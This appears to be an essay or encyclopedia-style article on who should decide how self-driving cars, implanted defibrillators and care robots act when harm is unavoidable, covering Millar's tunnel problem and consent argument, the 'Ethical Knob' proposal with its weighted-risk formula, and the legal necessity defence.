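# Should Users and Passengers Decide How Autonomous Systems Act When Lives Are at Stake?

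## What it means to have authority over a machine's choice

Self-driving cars, heart implants and many robots act without waiting for a person's instruction, and some of their actions can injure or kill. Somebody has to decide in advance how they will act. That is usually an engineer or a company, but it could also be a doctor, a legislature, or the person who rides in the car or carries the implant. Since about 2014, philosophers and lawyers have argued over whether the passenger or patient has a special claim to make the decision.

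Much of the argument starts from the tunnel problem, an invented case that Jason Millar, a philosopher then teaching robot ethics at Carleton University, set out in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An autonomous car is carrying one person along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the entrance. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either keep going and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. This is an *unavoidable-harm case*, one in which every available action is likely to hurt someone.

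Millar used the story to ask what the car should do and who may decide what it does. He complained that commentators had hardly discussed the second question. The questions are separate, because a person can have a firm answer to one and none to the other. A nurse may think her patient is wrong to refuse resuscitation and still accept that the refusal binds her. Similarly, someone might believe that a decent passenger would choose the wall, but that nobody else may choose it for him.

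*User authority*, an answer to the second question, is a user's justified claim to decide how a system acts. Others must respect this claim even where they would choose differently, since a claim that held only when everyone agreed with the user would give her no authority. Millar thought that users have such a claim in cases like the tunnel problem, by analogy with a patient's consent to treatment.

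### What authority is not

A person can have authority over a machine without having control, which is the physical or technical power to make it do one thing rather than another. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) shocks the heart out of a potentially lethal rhythm. Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a patient who asked to have his removed. He had been told that it had saved his life at least twice, and that without it he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. He was competent and did not change his mind, but the hospital's ethics consultation went on for more than eight months. On the ordinary view in medical ethics, a competent patient has the authority to decide whether such a treatment continues. This patient lacked control, because he could not remove the device himself, and those able to remove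 it spent those months consulting and arguing.

Engineers at a carmaker can write crash behaviour into the software, but Millar argued in Robohub that this technical ability does not by itself entitle them to impose a moral decision on everyone who rides in the car.

To be responsible for an outcome is to have to answer for it, morally or legally. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) imagines a car whose passenger chooses in advance whose life it will favour. The paper holds that if the control allows an illegal setting and the passenger selects it, the passenger would be liable, and so would the manufacturer or programmer who designed the control that way. The manufacturer would then answer for a choice that somebody else made. The claim that whoever will bear the blame should *therefore* make the choice needs a separate argument.

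Wanting a machine to act a certain way, even on principle, also isn't enough to give a user authority over its choice. In *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp discusses Millar's case and notes that Millar himself limits what users may choose, since it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males. Even a user's sincere preference for such a program would give nobody a reason to install it.

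Crisp saw that this limit is awkward for Millar. If users may choose because their moral convictions matter, Millar has to explain why those convictions matter only within a certain range. Crisp suggested instead that the tunnel problem may have a right answer, somewhere within a range that excludes the sexist rules, but that nobody knows which answer it is. In that case it might make sense to let individuals choose. The practical result is the same as Millar's, but the user's position is much weaker. Millar gives her the decision because it concerns her own life and convictions, whereas on Crisp's explanation she has it because nobody else knows better, and she would presumably lose it if somebody did.

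### Owner, user, passenger, third party

Writers on the subject are imprecise about who "the user" is. Millar spoke of drivers, although a fully autonomous car has none. Patrick Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, described a customer adjusting a car "which he paid for". Contissa and his co-authors give the choice to the passenger, while Crisp, summarising Millar, gives it to the purchaser. These terms suggest different reasons for letting someone decide. Paying for a car suggests a property right, while riding in it suggests a life at stake, and it is not obvious that both reasons support the same person.

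The tunnel problem hides the difference because one person seems to fill every role inside the car. In a robotaxi, the roles are easier to tell apart. The *owner* is a company that is not on board. The *user* is whoever ordered the ride and chose the destination. The *passengers* are everyone inside, including a small child who ordered nothing and could not legally decide anything. A *third party* is anyone outside whom the car may harm, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The blog post *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?* (2024) quotes Waymo's rider rules, which forbid people in its driverless taxis to sit in the driver's seat or touch the vehicle controls. These users and passengers have almost no control over the driving, but as the ICD patient illustrates, that does not settle whether they have authority over any of it.

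People also change roles. A woman may ride in her own car on Monday, take a robotaxi on Tuesday, and cross the road in front of such cars on Wednesday. A rule that puts passengers first protects her on Monday and Tuesday but endangers her on Wednesday. If she claims authority as a passenger over how a car acts in a crash, she has to consider that strangers would have the same authority when she is the pedestrian.

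### Who bears the risk

Some choices put only the user in danger. The ICD patient's choice comes close to this, because he is the one who dies if he is wrong about the device.

Other choices affect several users at once. If Millar's car carried a second passenger, swerving into the wall would also kill someone who may have wanted the opposite. Contissa and his co-authors expect that people would change the setting depending on who is travelling, such as when a child is on board. That works for a parent, but it doesn't settle whose setting applies when two strangers share a taxi, and the car can follow only one.

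A third group of choices puts people outside the vehicle at risk. These people did not order the ride, do not benefit from it, and will usually never know what setting the approaching car is using.

The sorting matters because the most familiar defence of individual choice covers only the first group. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) discusses in connection with self-driving cars, allows society to use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. The principle protects a man who wants his defibrillator out, but not a passenger who wants his car to run down a child. *Paternalism* means overriding a competent person's choice for that person's own good, so a legislature that bans a setting to protect pedestrians may be making a mistake, but it is not being paternalistic towards passengers. An argument that succeeds for implants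 therefore applies to cars only with an extra premise about the people outside, and much of the disagreement over user authority is about whether anyone can supply that premise.

The tunnel problem is hard to classify because a lone passenger who chooses the wall endangers himself, while one who chooses to go straight on endangers the child. Crisp observed that few people would call it wrong for a driver to swerve and save the child at the cost of her own life, whereas many would object to her driving on. He argued that, other things equal, designers should program cars to spare the innocent child. One of his readers replied that people approve of the swerve because the driver gives up her life freely, and that few would approve of forcing her to do it. If the reader is right, it matters who made the choice, even when the car does the same thing.

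Some defenders of user choice also accept a limit here. Contissa and colleagues would let passengers decide only in dilemmas where their own lives are at stake. In one of their cases, a car will kill several pedestrians if it stays on course and one passer-by if it swerves, but its passenger is safe either way. They conclude that the passenger's setting is then irrelevant and that the car should take the path with the fewest deaths.

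### Ethics settings and the candidates for choosing them

An *ethics setting* is a rule or weighting, fixed in advance, that determines whom a system protects when harm is unavoidable. With a *personal ethics setting*, each user chooses the rule. With a *mandatory ethics setting*, the state requires the same rule in every system of a given kind. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović favours a third option, a car with no rule for preferring one human life to another.

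"Personal" and "mandatory" describe who chooses a setting, not what the setting is. A personal setting can be selfless, as in Millar's example of a very old driver who would always give up her life for a child's. Bracanović acknowledges that personal settings need not be selfish, but assumes for the sake of his argument that most passengers would put themselves first. The mandatory setting he discusses treats everyone affected alike, but a state could in principle order every car to protect its passengers.

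The distinction between personal and mandatory settings also misses a common arrangement, in which a manufacturer picks the rule, locks it into the software, and sells the car in a country with no law on the matter. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push such a manufacturer towards protecting passengers, since passengers choose which car to buy or hire. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (Formosa, 2022) defends a mixed arrangement, in which the user may alter mandated defaults within limits. Even if a car has no ethics setting, someone has decided how it will act. Hölzer, for example, recommends that the car simply brake in its lane by default, and a car that does so will still hit whoever is in the lane if it cannot stop.

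Three main groups could make these decisions. The first is individual users, whose lives may be at stake or who may bear the blame. The second is professionals such as engineers, clinicians and operators, who have a competing claim based on their expertise, duty of care and accountability. The third is the public, acting either through broad acceptance, which surveys try to measure, or through legislation.

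### Ordinary driving

The philosophers Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident scenarios have dominated the discussion of how to program these cars. Such scenarios are very rare for any one car but may add up across the world's traffic. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* starts from an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven each year and supposes one dilemma in every 12 billion miles, which would make about 1,000 a year. Because the rate is purely hypothetical, the figure only illustrates the effect of scale. German ethics guidelines, which the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School has discussed, ask engineers to design the technology so that dilemmas do not arise.

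Even if engineers managed that, they would still be distributing risk. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* that he had expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or the pedestrians, but the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. He explains that no car moving faster than walking pace is certain to miss a child who runs out at the last second, yet walking pace is too slow to be practical. Any speed people would accept therefore puts people in the road at some risk to save passengers time.

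Following distance involves a similar trade-off. A short gap may save the passenger a little time, but it leaves less room to brake, which also endangers the people in the vehicle ahead, who gain nothing from it. Another case is how readily the car passes people. A reader of Crisp's post proposed that driverless cars should never overtake cyclists, and accepted that this would hold the cars to roughly 15 to 20 kilometres an hour in towns. Passengers would then have slower journeys for the sake of cyclists' safety.

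Human drivers already make such choices, and not always fairly. Himmelreich cites research from Portland in which twice as many cars passed waiting black pedestrians as white ones. With software, one company's decision about crosswalks governs every car that runs its code. That decision could be unfair even if the total number of crashes fell. Hölzer warns that a system tuned to reduce that total could move danger from the people inside vehicles to the more vulnerable people outside.

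He also gives a technical reason to take ordinary driving seriously. In December 2025, he wrote that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are in front of them. Many of the ethics settings that philosophers debate would need that information. Choosing a speed or a following distance doesn't require it, and the choice affects every trip.

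Another comment under Crisp's post shows that a question of authority can arise without a dilemma. Suppose manufacturers find that driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit would prevent almost all the remaining collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. They reprogram their cars accordingly, and journeys take 25 per cent longer. May an owner switch back to the full limit? She would save time without breaking any speed law or choosing anyone's death, but nearly all of the added risk would fall on people outside the car.

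## The argument from self-determination and medical consent

Millar's case for letting users decide begins in the hospital. Well into the twentieth century, doctors made intimate decisions for their patients, sometimes against the patients' stated wishes, and commonly lied to them on principle. Medicine now regards this as wrong. Millar worries that engineers will bring it back by accident, through the settings they build into machines. He presented the argument to a conference in Chicago in *Technology as moral proxy* (2014) and then to the readers of an engineering magazine in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015). It has three premises and a conclusion:

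1. Some devices, because of how somebody has set them, give what Millar calls "material answers to moral questions" that come up while a person is using them.
2. Such a device is a *moral proxy*, which means that it carries out a moral decision on behalf of whoever set it.
3. A proxy should follow the wishes of the person it properly acts for.
4. Designers should therefore leave these choices to the user where they reasonably can, and make sure she understands them.

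The opening premise goes against the common view that artefacts are morally neutral and that only their makers and users can be judged morally. It does not require machines to have minds, because Millar is content for designers to treat a device *as if* it were a proxy. The fact that a defibrillator cannot think is therefore no objection, since its settings still reflect somebody's decision.

A more serious difficulty is that Millar uses "proxy" both for whose wishes a car follows and for who was entitled to decide. If Google's engineers program a car always to protect its passenger, then on Millar's account the car is Google's proxy and follows Google's wishes perfectly. That alone doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. His conclusion also requires that the decision belonged to the user in the first place. In medicine hardly anyone disputes this, since the patient's own body and death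 are at issue. For cars, Millar has to argue for it, and most of what is contestable in his position is in that argument.

Millar limits the argument to what he calls hard cases, in which each option is better in some respects and there is no truth about which is better overall. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016) takes this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. If the tunnel problem had a correct answer, engineers could perhaps claim the right to install it. Millar thinks that it has none, and that even if 99 per cent of users preferred to sacrifice the child, designers would not gain the moral authority to hard-code that choice. The lack of a correct answer weakens the experts' claim, but it doesn't show that the user should decide, because a legislature or a coin toss could also settle the question. The user's claim needs a positive reason of its own,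 and Millar finds the clearest one in the case of the defibrillator.

### The defibrillator and its switch

Millar's patient, Jane, is fictional but based on first-person accounts of living with an ICD. In the 2016 version, the device has saved her life twice, and she is now dying of pancreatic cancer. She asks her doctors not to restart her heart when it stops, and to turn the ICD off so that it does not shock her as she dies. Patients often compare the shocks to being kicked in the chest by a horse. Her healthcare team agrees to withhold cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but the physician in charge of the ICD refuses to deactivate it because he thinks that would be a kind of assisted suicide.

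The fear behind her request is realistic. James Tulsky, then head of palliative care at Duke University, told Medical Xpress (2013) that an active ICD will keep shocking the heart of someone who is dying of heart failure, which is traumatic for the patient and everyone present.

The ICD has no neutral setting, so leaving it on or turning it off amounts to a decision about resuscitation. While it is on, Jane has delegated to it both the decision to attempt resuscitation and the attempt itself. Turning it off has the same effect as giving a human team a do-not-resuscitate order. An ICD that could not be turned off would be a faithful proxy only for patients who want resuscitation, which is why Millar calls a switch "an ethical design requirement". An engineer who left out the switch to save money would be making that moral decision for every future patient.

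Whether a device has an off switch is a separate question from who may use it. In the United States, as I.M. Matters (2008) explained to physicians, patients may refuse treatment or ask for its withdrawal even if they will die as a result, and the clinician's job is to understand the patient's reasons and make sure that she is informed. A clinician can easily program the device off by holding a wand to it, without surgery and, according to a researcher whom Medical Xpress interviewed, without risk. Jane has the authority to decide, but she has no wand, and the man who controls the device disagrees with her. His position is also hard to reconcile with that of his colleagues, who will let her die by withholding one method of restarting her heart while he insists on another.

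One could reply that the gatekeeper is there for her safety, because some patients who could switch off their own ICDs would do it by accident, in a bad week, or while confused. Millar accepts that designers must guard against accidents, and allows that the present arrangement may be a considered compromise between safety and autonomy. But he doubts that they should guard against deliberate, competent acts by the person the device is supposed to serve. He argues that assuming patients need an expert between themselves and the switch repeats the assumption that supported medical paternalism.

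I.M. Matters' description of the clinician's duty suggests that his argument here is a little hasty. A clinician can sometimes learn from a conversation whether a patient's decision is considered or desperate, but a switch provides no such check. A gatekeeper who confirms that the patient understands her decision respects her authority if he then complies, but takes it from her if he refuses because he disagrees. Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a real patient who wanted his ICD removed rather than deactivated. His case complicates the matter further because removal required surgery, and a right to refuse treatment does not obviously include a right to an operation.

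### Would a passenger's choice count as consent?

Medicine puts respect for patients' choices into practice through informed consent, for which Millar lists four conditions. The patient must be able to understand the implications, choose voluntarily and without undue pressure, and have a reasonably full set of options. Her consent must also be ongoing, so that she can change her mind at any time. Millar wants the same practice for cars, so it is fair to ask how well a passenger would meet each condition.

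Understanding is the hardest to ensure. Jane has a diagnosis, a prognosis, and clinicians who must check whether she understands them. A passenger is choosing for a crash that will probably never happen and that nobody can describe in detail beforehand. A good explanation might give a sober adult a fair idea of what a setting does, but robotaxis also carry drunk passengers, and an on-screen menu can't detect who is fit to use it.

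Relatives can pressure patients, and doctors know to watch for it. A passenger might likewise face pressure from a spouse in the next seat, an employer who owns the car, or an insurer that charges less for one of the settings. The passenger's choice could still be voluntary, but someone would have to guard against this pressure, as a doctor does when she asks a patient's family to leave the room.

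Turning an ICD on or off covers most of what a patient could reasonably want from it. But a full set of options for a car would include some that nobody should have, such as the sexist program in Crisp's post. Somebody must therefore shorten the list, and whoever does so makes part of the decision before the user sees any options.

The last condition is the one the passenger meets best. She can change the setting between journeys, though not in the milliseconds before a collision. Jane is similarly limited, since a dangerous heart rhythm may leave her unable to say anything. Both have to decide in advance, but the passenger can change her mind without asking a physician.

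Millar also warns that a user who never learns that her device makes a moral choice by default has surrendered some authority, and that this is worse if she would have chosen differently. He suggests that engineers make users activate such modes explicitly. That would make consent more likely, though people used to clicking through terms of service may click through this too.

*The heart of the matter* (2019), a conference paper on patient autonomy and technology design, also uses a fictional heart patient with implants to compare medical ethics with the ethics of technology. It proposes *adapting* informed consent and decisional capacity to technology design, and looks for differences between the two fields as well as overlap. Adaptation seems right for cars. Each of Millar's conditions could apply to a passenger in some form, but in medicine a trained person in the room does much of the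 work of meeting them, and a car has no such person.

### From the patient to the child in the road

The four conditions concern only the person choosing, which is enough for Jane but not for a passenger whose choice may kill a child.

In the 2015 article, the passenger in the tunnel is called Steve. Millar argues that Steve is the right person to decide because his life, and not the manufacturer's, is directly at risk. This is a good argument for letting Steve decide instead of the manufacturer, but the child's life is at risk just as directly, so if having one's life at stake gives a person authority, the child has as much of it as Steve. The comparison with medical consent weakens Steve's claim further. A patient can consent to what doctors do to her, but she cannot consent for another patient. The child in the road doesn't know about the setting, has no options, and has agreed to nothing.

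The charge of paternalism has the same limit. Millar holds that keeping Steve out of the decision is always paternalistic, even if the car happens to do what he would have wanted. If Steve would rather die than run over a child and the manufacturer's software protects him anyway, that is paternalism in the ordinary sense. But if he wants to live and the software steers him into the wall, he has a very serious complaint that the manufacturer sacrificed him for someone else. Since this wasn't done for his own good, the history of doctors who thought they knew best is little help in judging it.

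Millar's own examples often involve self-sacrifice. Steve may feel morally obliged to risk his life for a child. Sarah, who takes his place in the 2016 paper, might choose to sacrifice herself. The very old driver in the Robohub article is another example. These people make user authority attractive because they are asking for less protection. A passenger who asks for more, at a child's expense, is choosing from the same options, but the medical analogy barely supports his choice.

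The argument still gives a competent passenger who is alone in the car a strong claim to give up her own protection, but only a weak claim to shift danger onto others. The second claim has some force because people may care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives, and we often forgive them for acting on that preference in an emergency. But forgiving someone for this does not mean we owe her a machine that will do it on request.

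Even the strong claim is a little weaker than Jane's. She wants other people to stop doing something to her body, which is the kind of demand that carries the most weight in medical ethics. Steve wants a manufacturer to build a car that will drive him into a wall. That is closer to asking for help than to refusing treatment, and a manufacturer might decline without disrespecting him, for example because the car could mistake a plastic bag for a child. The argument supports offering the option once the technology can carry it out reliably. It would also support letting passengers lower their own priority but not raise it. It does not establish what the default should be.

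### Millar's attempts to draw the line

Designers make thousands of decisions for users, most of them harmless, so Millar needs a way to identify the harmful ones. His dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* (2015), offers what he calls a rudimentary taxonomy of delegation to separate ethically permissible automated decisions from impermissible ones, and combines it with a practical tool for designers and regulators.

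The 2016 paper develops a tool of this kind. In it, Millar concedes that some paternalism is acceptable. Once a patient in intensive care has consented to a course of treatment, a nurse can choose among a range of drugs without asking again, provided she stays within the standard of care. If the course of treatment changes, she or a colleague must ask the patient for consent again. Engineers customarily have wide authority over their designs but no comparable standard. Millar suspects that users would object if they noticed how much authority engineers have, and cites a small reader poll on the tunnel problem as support.

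His tool is a form with twelve sections. Designers describe the robot and the situation, and list their own reasons for limiting the user, the harms and benefits to her, and the interests of other people. They also ask what kind of human relationship the robot's job resembles, and what it implies about respecting a person's choices. Finally they pick a level of user control. At the lowest level, experts or policymakers fix the behaviour and tell the user little about it. At the next level, they still fix it but explain it in detail. Above that, the user sets it in consultation with experts, and at the highest level she sets or overrides it on her own. The scrutiny should be proportional, with engineers who have some training handling routine cases and ethicists handling difficult ones.

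Millar fills in the form for an invented care robot called C-bot. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who lives alone, has broken her pelvis and arm, and the robot allows her to leave hospital early. She asks it for more and more alcohol until it refuses, citing her safety. C-bot's designers have sensible motives, since they fear lawsuits and another fall. But Millar notes that a home-care nurse may advise a patient to drink less but does not normally ration her drinks, that withdrawal could itself harm Mia, and that she would be at risk of falling drunk with or without a robot. He concludes that Mia should at least set the limit in consultation with experts, and that it would also be acceptable for her to set it alone. As a safeguard, C-bot could make her perform a task equivalent to getting up and fetching the bottle, and refuse the drink if she failed.

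I.M. Matters requires a clinician to understand a patient's reasons, which points to a gap in Millar's argument. Addiction is a standard reason to doubt whether a request expresses what a person wants on reflection, but Millar treats Mia's drinking as her autonomous choice. He may be right, as many alcoholics are legally and medically competent. The case depends on this assumption, though, and the form has no section for assessing competence, although it asks designers to record vulnerabilities.

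He completes the form only for Mia. For a car, the obvious answer in the section on human relationships is a chauffeur, which is awkward for his argument. A passenger tells a chauffeur where to go and may ask him to hurry, but she has no authority to order him to run someone over, and the chauffeur would be held responsible if he obeyed. If designers follow the tool and take their norms from this relationship, users get a great deal of say over destinations and comfort but very little over how the car treats pedestrians.

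The tool could accommodate people outside the car. Millar uses the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral situation a technology affects, including Jane's partner and the paramedics who might treat her. The child in the tunnel surely qualifies too. Yet he tends to focus on the customer. In another of his cases, a home robot called Jibo tells its owner's secrets to a woman he is dating in order to improve his chances with her. Millar discusses the owner's privacy and autonomy in the main text and the manipulation of the woman in a footnote, where he acknowledges that it is a serious problem.

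He presents the tool as a sketch that still needs testing in real design work, and he expects reviewers to reach different results depending on local norms. Designers who use it must write down whose choice they are restricting and why, but the tool alone does not settle which paternalism is acceptable.

A related proposal from engineering builds the limit into the software. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) discuss machines that reason from explicit rules. Designers can let the customer set some of these machines' parameters, then verify that no permitted value breaks a more general ethical principle. A car's software could check a one-directional setting in this way. Charisi and colleagues name three groups who need reassurance about a machine's ethics: its designers, its users, and the regulators who keep order in society. Pedestrians are not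 listed separately, so they must rely on the regulators unless designers or users take up their interests.

### Several users, and users who cannot choose

Millar holds that a proxy should do no more than carry out one person's wishes, but no device can carry out the wishes of two people who want opposite things.

Suppose two adults share a car, and one would have it hit a wall to save a child while the other would not. The first has a strong claim to give up her own protection, but she cannot do so without giving up his. The argument from consent therefore supports a unanimity rule, under which the car sacrifices its passengers only if everyone on board has agreed. The argument does not determine what the car should do if someone has not agreed.

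Children cannot consent, so unanimity is impossible when one is on board. In medicine, a proxy, often a parent, decides for them and must act in the child's interests. Millar recounts a Canadian case, *Re S.D.*, in which the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they believed it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that their refusal was not in his best interests. If parents may not refuse such an operation, a father willing to die for a stranger's child presumably may not commit his own daughter to die with him. A self-sacrificing setting would therefore have to switch off whenever a child was in the car.

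A proxy for an adult who has lost competence, such as a passenger with advanced dementia, is supposed to choose what that person would have chosen. A setting the passenger chose earlier might be good evidence of that, much as an advance directive is. It would be weaker evidence if she chose it years ago, for a different car, or without reading the screen.

A care robot that looks after two people faces these conflicts daily, usually with less at stake. If a husband and wife call for it at the same time, one has to wait. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a public setting. In its example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help reaching a pharmacy.

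Each user registers through an app and fills in an *ethical profile*, ranking from 1 to 5 how much precedence various kinds of people should get. The ranks apply to everyone equally, so Alice cannot simply put herself first. She can only say, for example, that people with small children deserve a 4 and elderly people a 2. The software then simulates a negotiation. It makes an offer for one user by disclosing one of that user's conditions at a time, and scores the offer with the *other* user's ranks:

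$$U = I_R(\text{sender's offer}) - I_R(\text{receiver's full claim})$$

Here $I_R$ is the sum of the ranks that the receiver's own profile gives to these conditions. If $U$ is above zero, the receiver's side accepts, and the sender gets the robot. If not, the two swap roles and the software makes a counter-offer.

Bob, who is interrupting, makes the first offer by disclosing his age. Alice's profile gives his age a 2, her child a 4 and her urgency a 3, so $U = 2 - 7 = -5$ and her side rejects the offer. Suppose her side's counter-offer discloses that she has a small child. Bob's profile gives people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4, so $U = 5 - 4 = 1$ and his side accepts. Alice keeps the robot because Bob's own profile ranks her claim above his. When no such agreement exists, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies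 override this process.

This is an ingenious way to respect both people, because whenever the negotiation succeeds, the person who has to wait has in effect endorsed the reason. The evidence that it works is so far only technical. Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, with either person interrupting. In simulation, the software's output matched all 90 answers. Since those answers came from the same profiles the software used, the result shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule is fair or that a real person in Bob's position would accept the decision. The team proposes later studies with real users and trials on physical robots.

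In separate tests with larger profiles, a decision took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, and most of that time went to starting the software for the interrupting user. This delay is acceptable in a shopping mall, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 to 22 metres in that time. Passengers could, however, resolve their disagreements before setting off.

Other limits matter more for user authority. The team designed the negotiation for two people, and handling three or more would require a further policy for combining the results of several pairings. The safeguards against lying are only partial. The robot can scan a boarding pass to confirm that someone is about to miss a flight, but otherwise the design largely assumes that users cooperate. Reichert and colleagues admit that designers may build in their own moral views when they choose which kinds of people users can rank, and they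 want ethicists or user groups to help draw up that list. Only registered customers have a profile, so someone the robot bumps into on its way to the pharmacy has no part in the negotiation.

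## The argument from responsibility and the adjustable crash setting

The comparison with medical consent gives a passenger only a weak claim to protect himself by harming a stranger, but criminal law can offer him more support. The *necessity defence*, which differs by country, may spare someone punishment for harming another person if he had no other way to avert a serious danger. A driver who saves his own life by harming a pedestrian may therefore escape punishment. Contissa and colleagues asked whether a passenger could have the same defence if he told his car in advance whom to save. If he could and an engineer who made that choice could not, that would be a legal reason to leave the choice to the passenger.

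The Ethical Knob is an imagined device with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers if that will save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always sacrifices people outside to save its passengers, and a more elaborate knob could also protect a passenger's family. In impartial mode, every life counts equally, so the car takes the path that kills the fewest people. If the paths would kill equal numbers, it follows a default or picks at random.

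### The same crashes with a driver, a programmer and a passenger

Besides the passer-by crash, which involves several pedestrians and one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues consider two cases in which the passenger is in danger. In the one-pedestrian crash, the car will kill a pedestrian if it stays on course and its passenger if it swerves. The crowd crash is the same but with several pedestrians.

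Suppose first that a human is driving and did nothing to create the danger. Contissa and colleagues think the driver could legally justify staying on course in all three crashes. In the passer-by crash, he can appeal to the difference between killing and letting die, since he would have to deliberately kill the passer-by to save the others. In the other two, swerving would kill him, so he can plead necessity. They think this holds even in the crowd crash, where several people die so that he can live.

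A programmer who made the same decisions at a desk would be in a worse position. He can't say that he merely let the pedestrians die, because he wrote the instruction to go straight as deliberately as he would have written one to swerve. He would also find it harder to plead necessity. Contissa and colleagues find that different countries' versions of the defence share two requirements. The person pleading it must have faced a present danger of serious bodily harm, which he did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and his response must be proportionate to that danger.

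The programmer was in no danger himself and saved one stranger by killing another. It is controversial whether necessity covers such a rescuer. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, whom Contissa and colleagues cite, argues that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others. Where that is the law, the programmer may have no lawful option in the one-pedestrian crash, because either instruction is an arbitrary choice between two lives. In the crowd crash, Contissa and colleagues think that no country's law would let him program the car to kill several people to save one passenger.

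The knob gives this decision to someone who will be in danger himself. In the one-pedestrian and crowd crashes, the car follows the passenger's setting, and necessity may excuse him for choosing egoistic mode. An instruction that would be criminal if an engineer fixed it might be excusable if the passenger chose it. He could still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge him more. The setting has no effect in the passer-by crash, where he is safe. He could not defend a choice to stay on course there by citing the difference between killing and letting die, because he, like the programmer, would have made the choice in advance.

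This defence depends on whose life is at stake, not on who owns the car. An owner who selects egoistic mode and then lends the car to an acquaintance has chosen between other people's lives, much as the programmer did. A robotaxi company that fixed the setting for its customers would be in the same position.

The necessity defence is also narrower in some places than this analysis assumes. In 1884, English judges rejected it and convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy to stay alive. An English passenger who chose egoistic mode could not safely rely on this defence.

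Even impartial mode requires a decision that the passenger does not make. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. Going straight causes fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. But the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, inspired by John Rawls, that minimises the loss to whoever would be worst off, which means the car should swerve. Contissa and colleagues object that a person who did not know which of the four she would be should prefer the car to go straight, since her chance of dying would be 0.225 instead of 0.45. They may well be right, but a passenger who selects "impartial" accepts somebody's answer to this dispute, probably without knowing that it exists.

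### Putting a number on selfishness

A car about to crash will rarely know for certain who would die. Contissa and colleagues therefore also describe a continuous dial. The passenger gives her own life a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, which leaves $1-x$ for the life of a third party. Let $p$ be the passenger's chance of dying if the car swerves, and $q$ the third party's chance of dying if it proceeds. The car multiplies each chance by the matching weight and takes the path with the smaller product, so it proceeds when

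$$(1-x)\,q < x\,p$$

In their example, the passenger sets $x = 0.6$, her risk from swerving is 0.5, and the third party's risk from proceeding is 0.9. Swerving scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and proceeding scores $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so the car swerves and endangers its passenger. If the third party's risk is only 0.7, proceeding scores 0.28 and the car goes straight. An impartial car, with $x = 0.5$, would swerve in both cases.

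Rearranging the inequality makes the passenger's choice easier to see:

$$\frac{q}{p} < \frac{x}{1-x}$$

The right-hand side is the weight the passenger gives her own life relative to a stranger's. At $x = 0.6$ it is 1.5, so the car will put the stranger at risk unless the danger to him would be at least one and a half times the danger to her. The table applies the rule to this example and to two more extreme ones from Contissa and colleagues.

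| Passenger's weight, $x$ | Exchange rate | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Third party's risk if it proceeds | Weighted risks (passenger, third party) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30, 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30, 0.28 | Proceeds |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095, 0.05 | Proceeds |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.0198, 0.01 | Proceeds |

At a setting of 0.95, the car takes a course certain to kill a pedestrian in order to spare its passenger a one-in-ten chance of death. At 0.99, it does the same to spare the passenger a one-in-fifty chance, although swerving would most probably have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this, and leave each legal system to set "the threshold for acceptable selfishness".

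Such a threshold would have to limit the exchange rate. If a legislature allowed a passenger to value her life at no more than $k$ times a stranger's, the dial would have to stop at $x = k/(1+k)$. A limit of 2 would stop it at about 0.67. For the car to swerve in the one-in-ten case, the limit would have to be below 10, so the dial would have to stop below about 0.91. Any finite limit also rules out the original egoistic mode, in which $x = 1$, the stranger's life has no weight, and the car would kill him to avoid the slightest risk to its passenger.

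A passenger could easily misread the dial. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, but the smaller turn from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 19 to 99. A screen that displayed the exchange rate would give her a much better idea of what she was choosing.

The car also multiplies each weighted risk by the number of people who face it. With four passengers and two third parties, the example in the first row becomes $4 \times 0.30 = 1.2$ against $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$, and the car proceeds. An impartial car would also proceed, by 1.0 to 0.9, so the choice isn't selfish.

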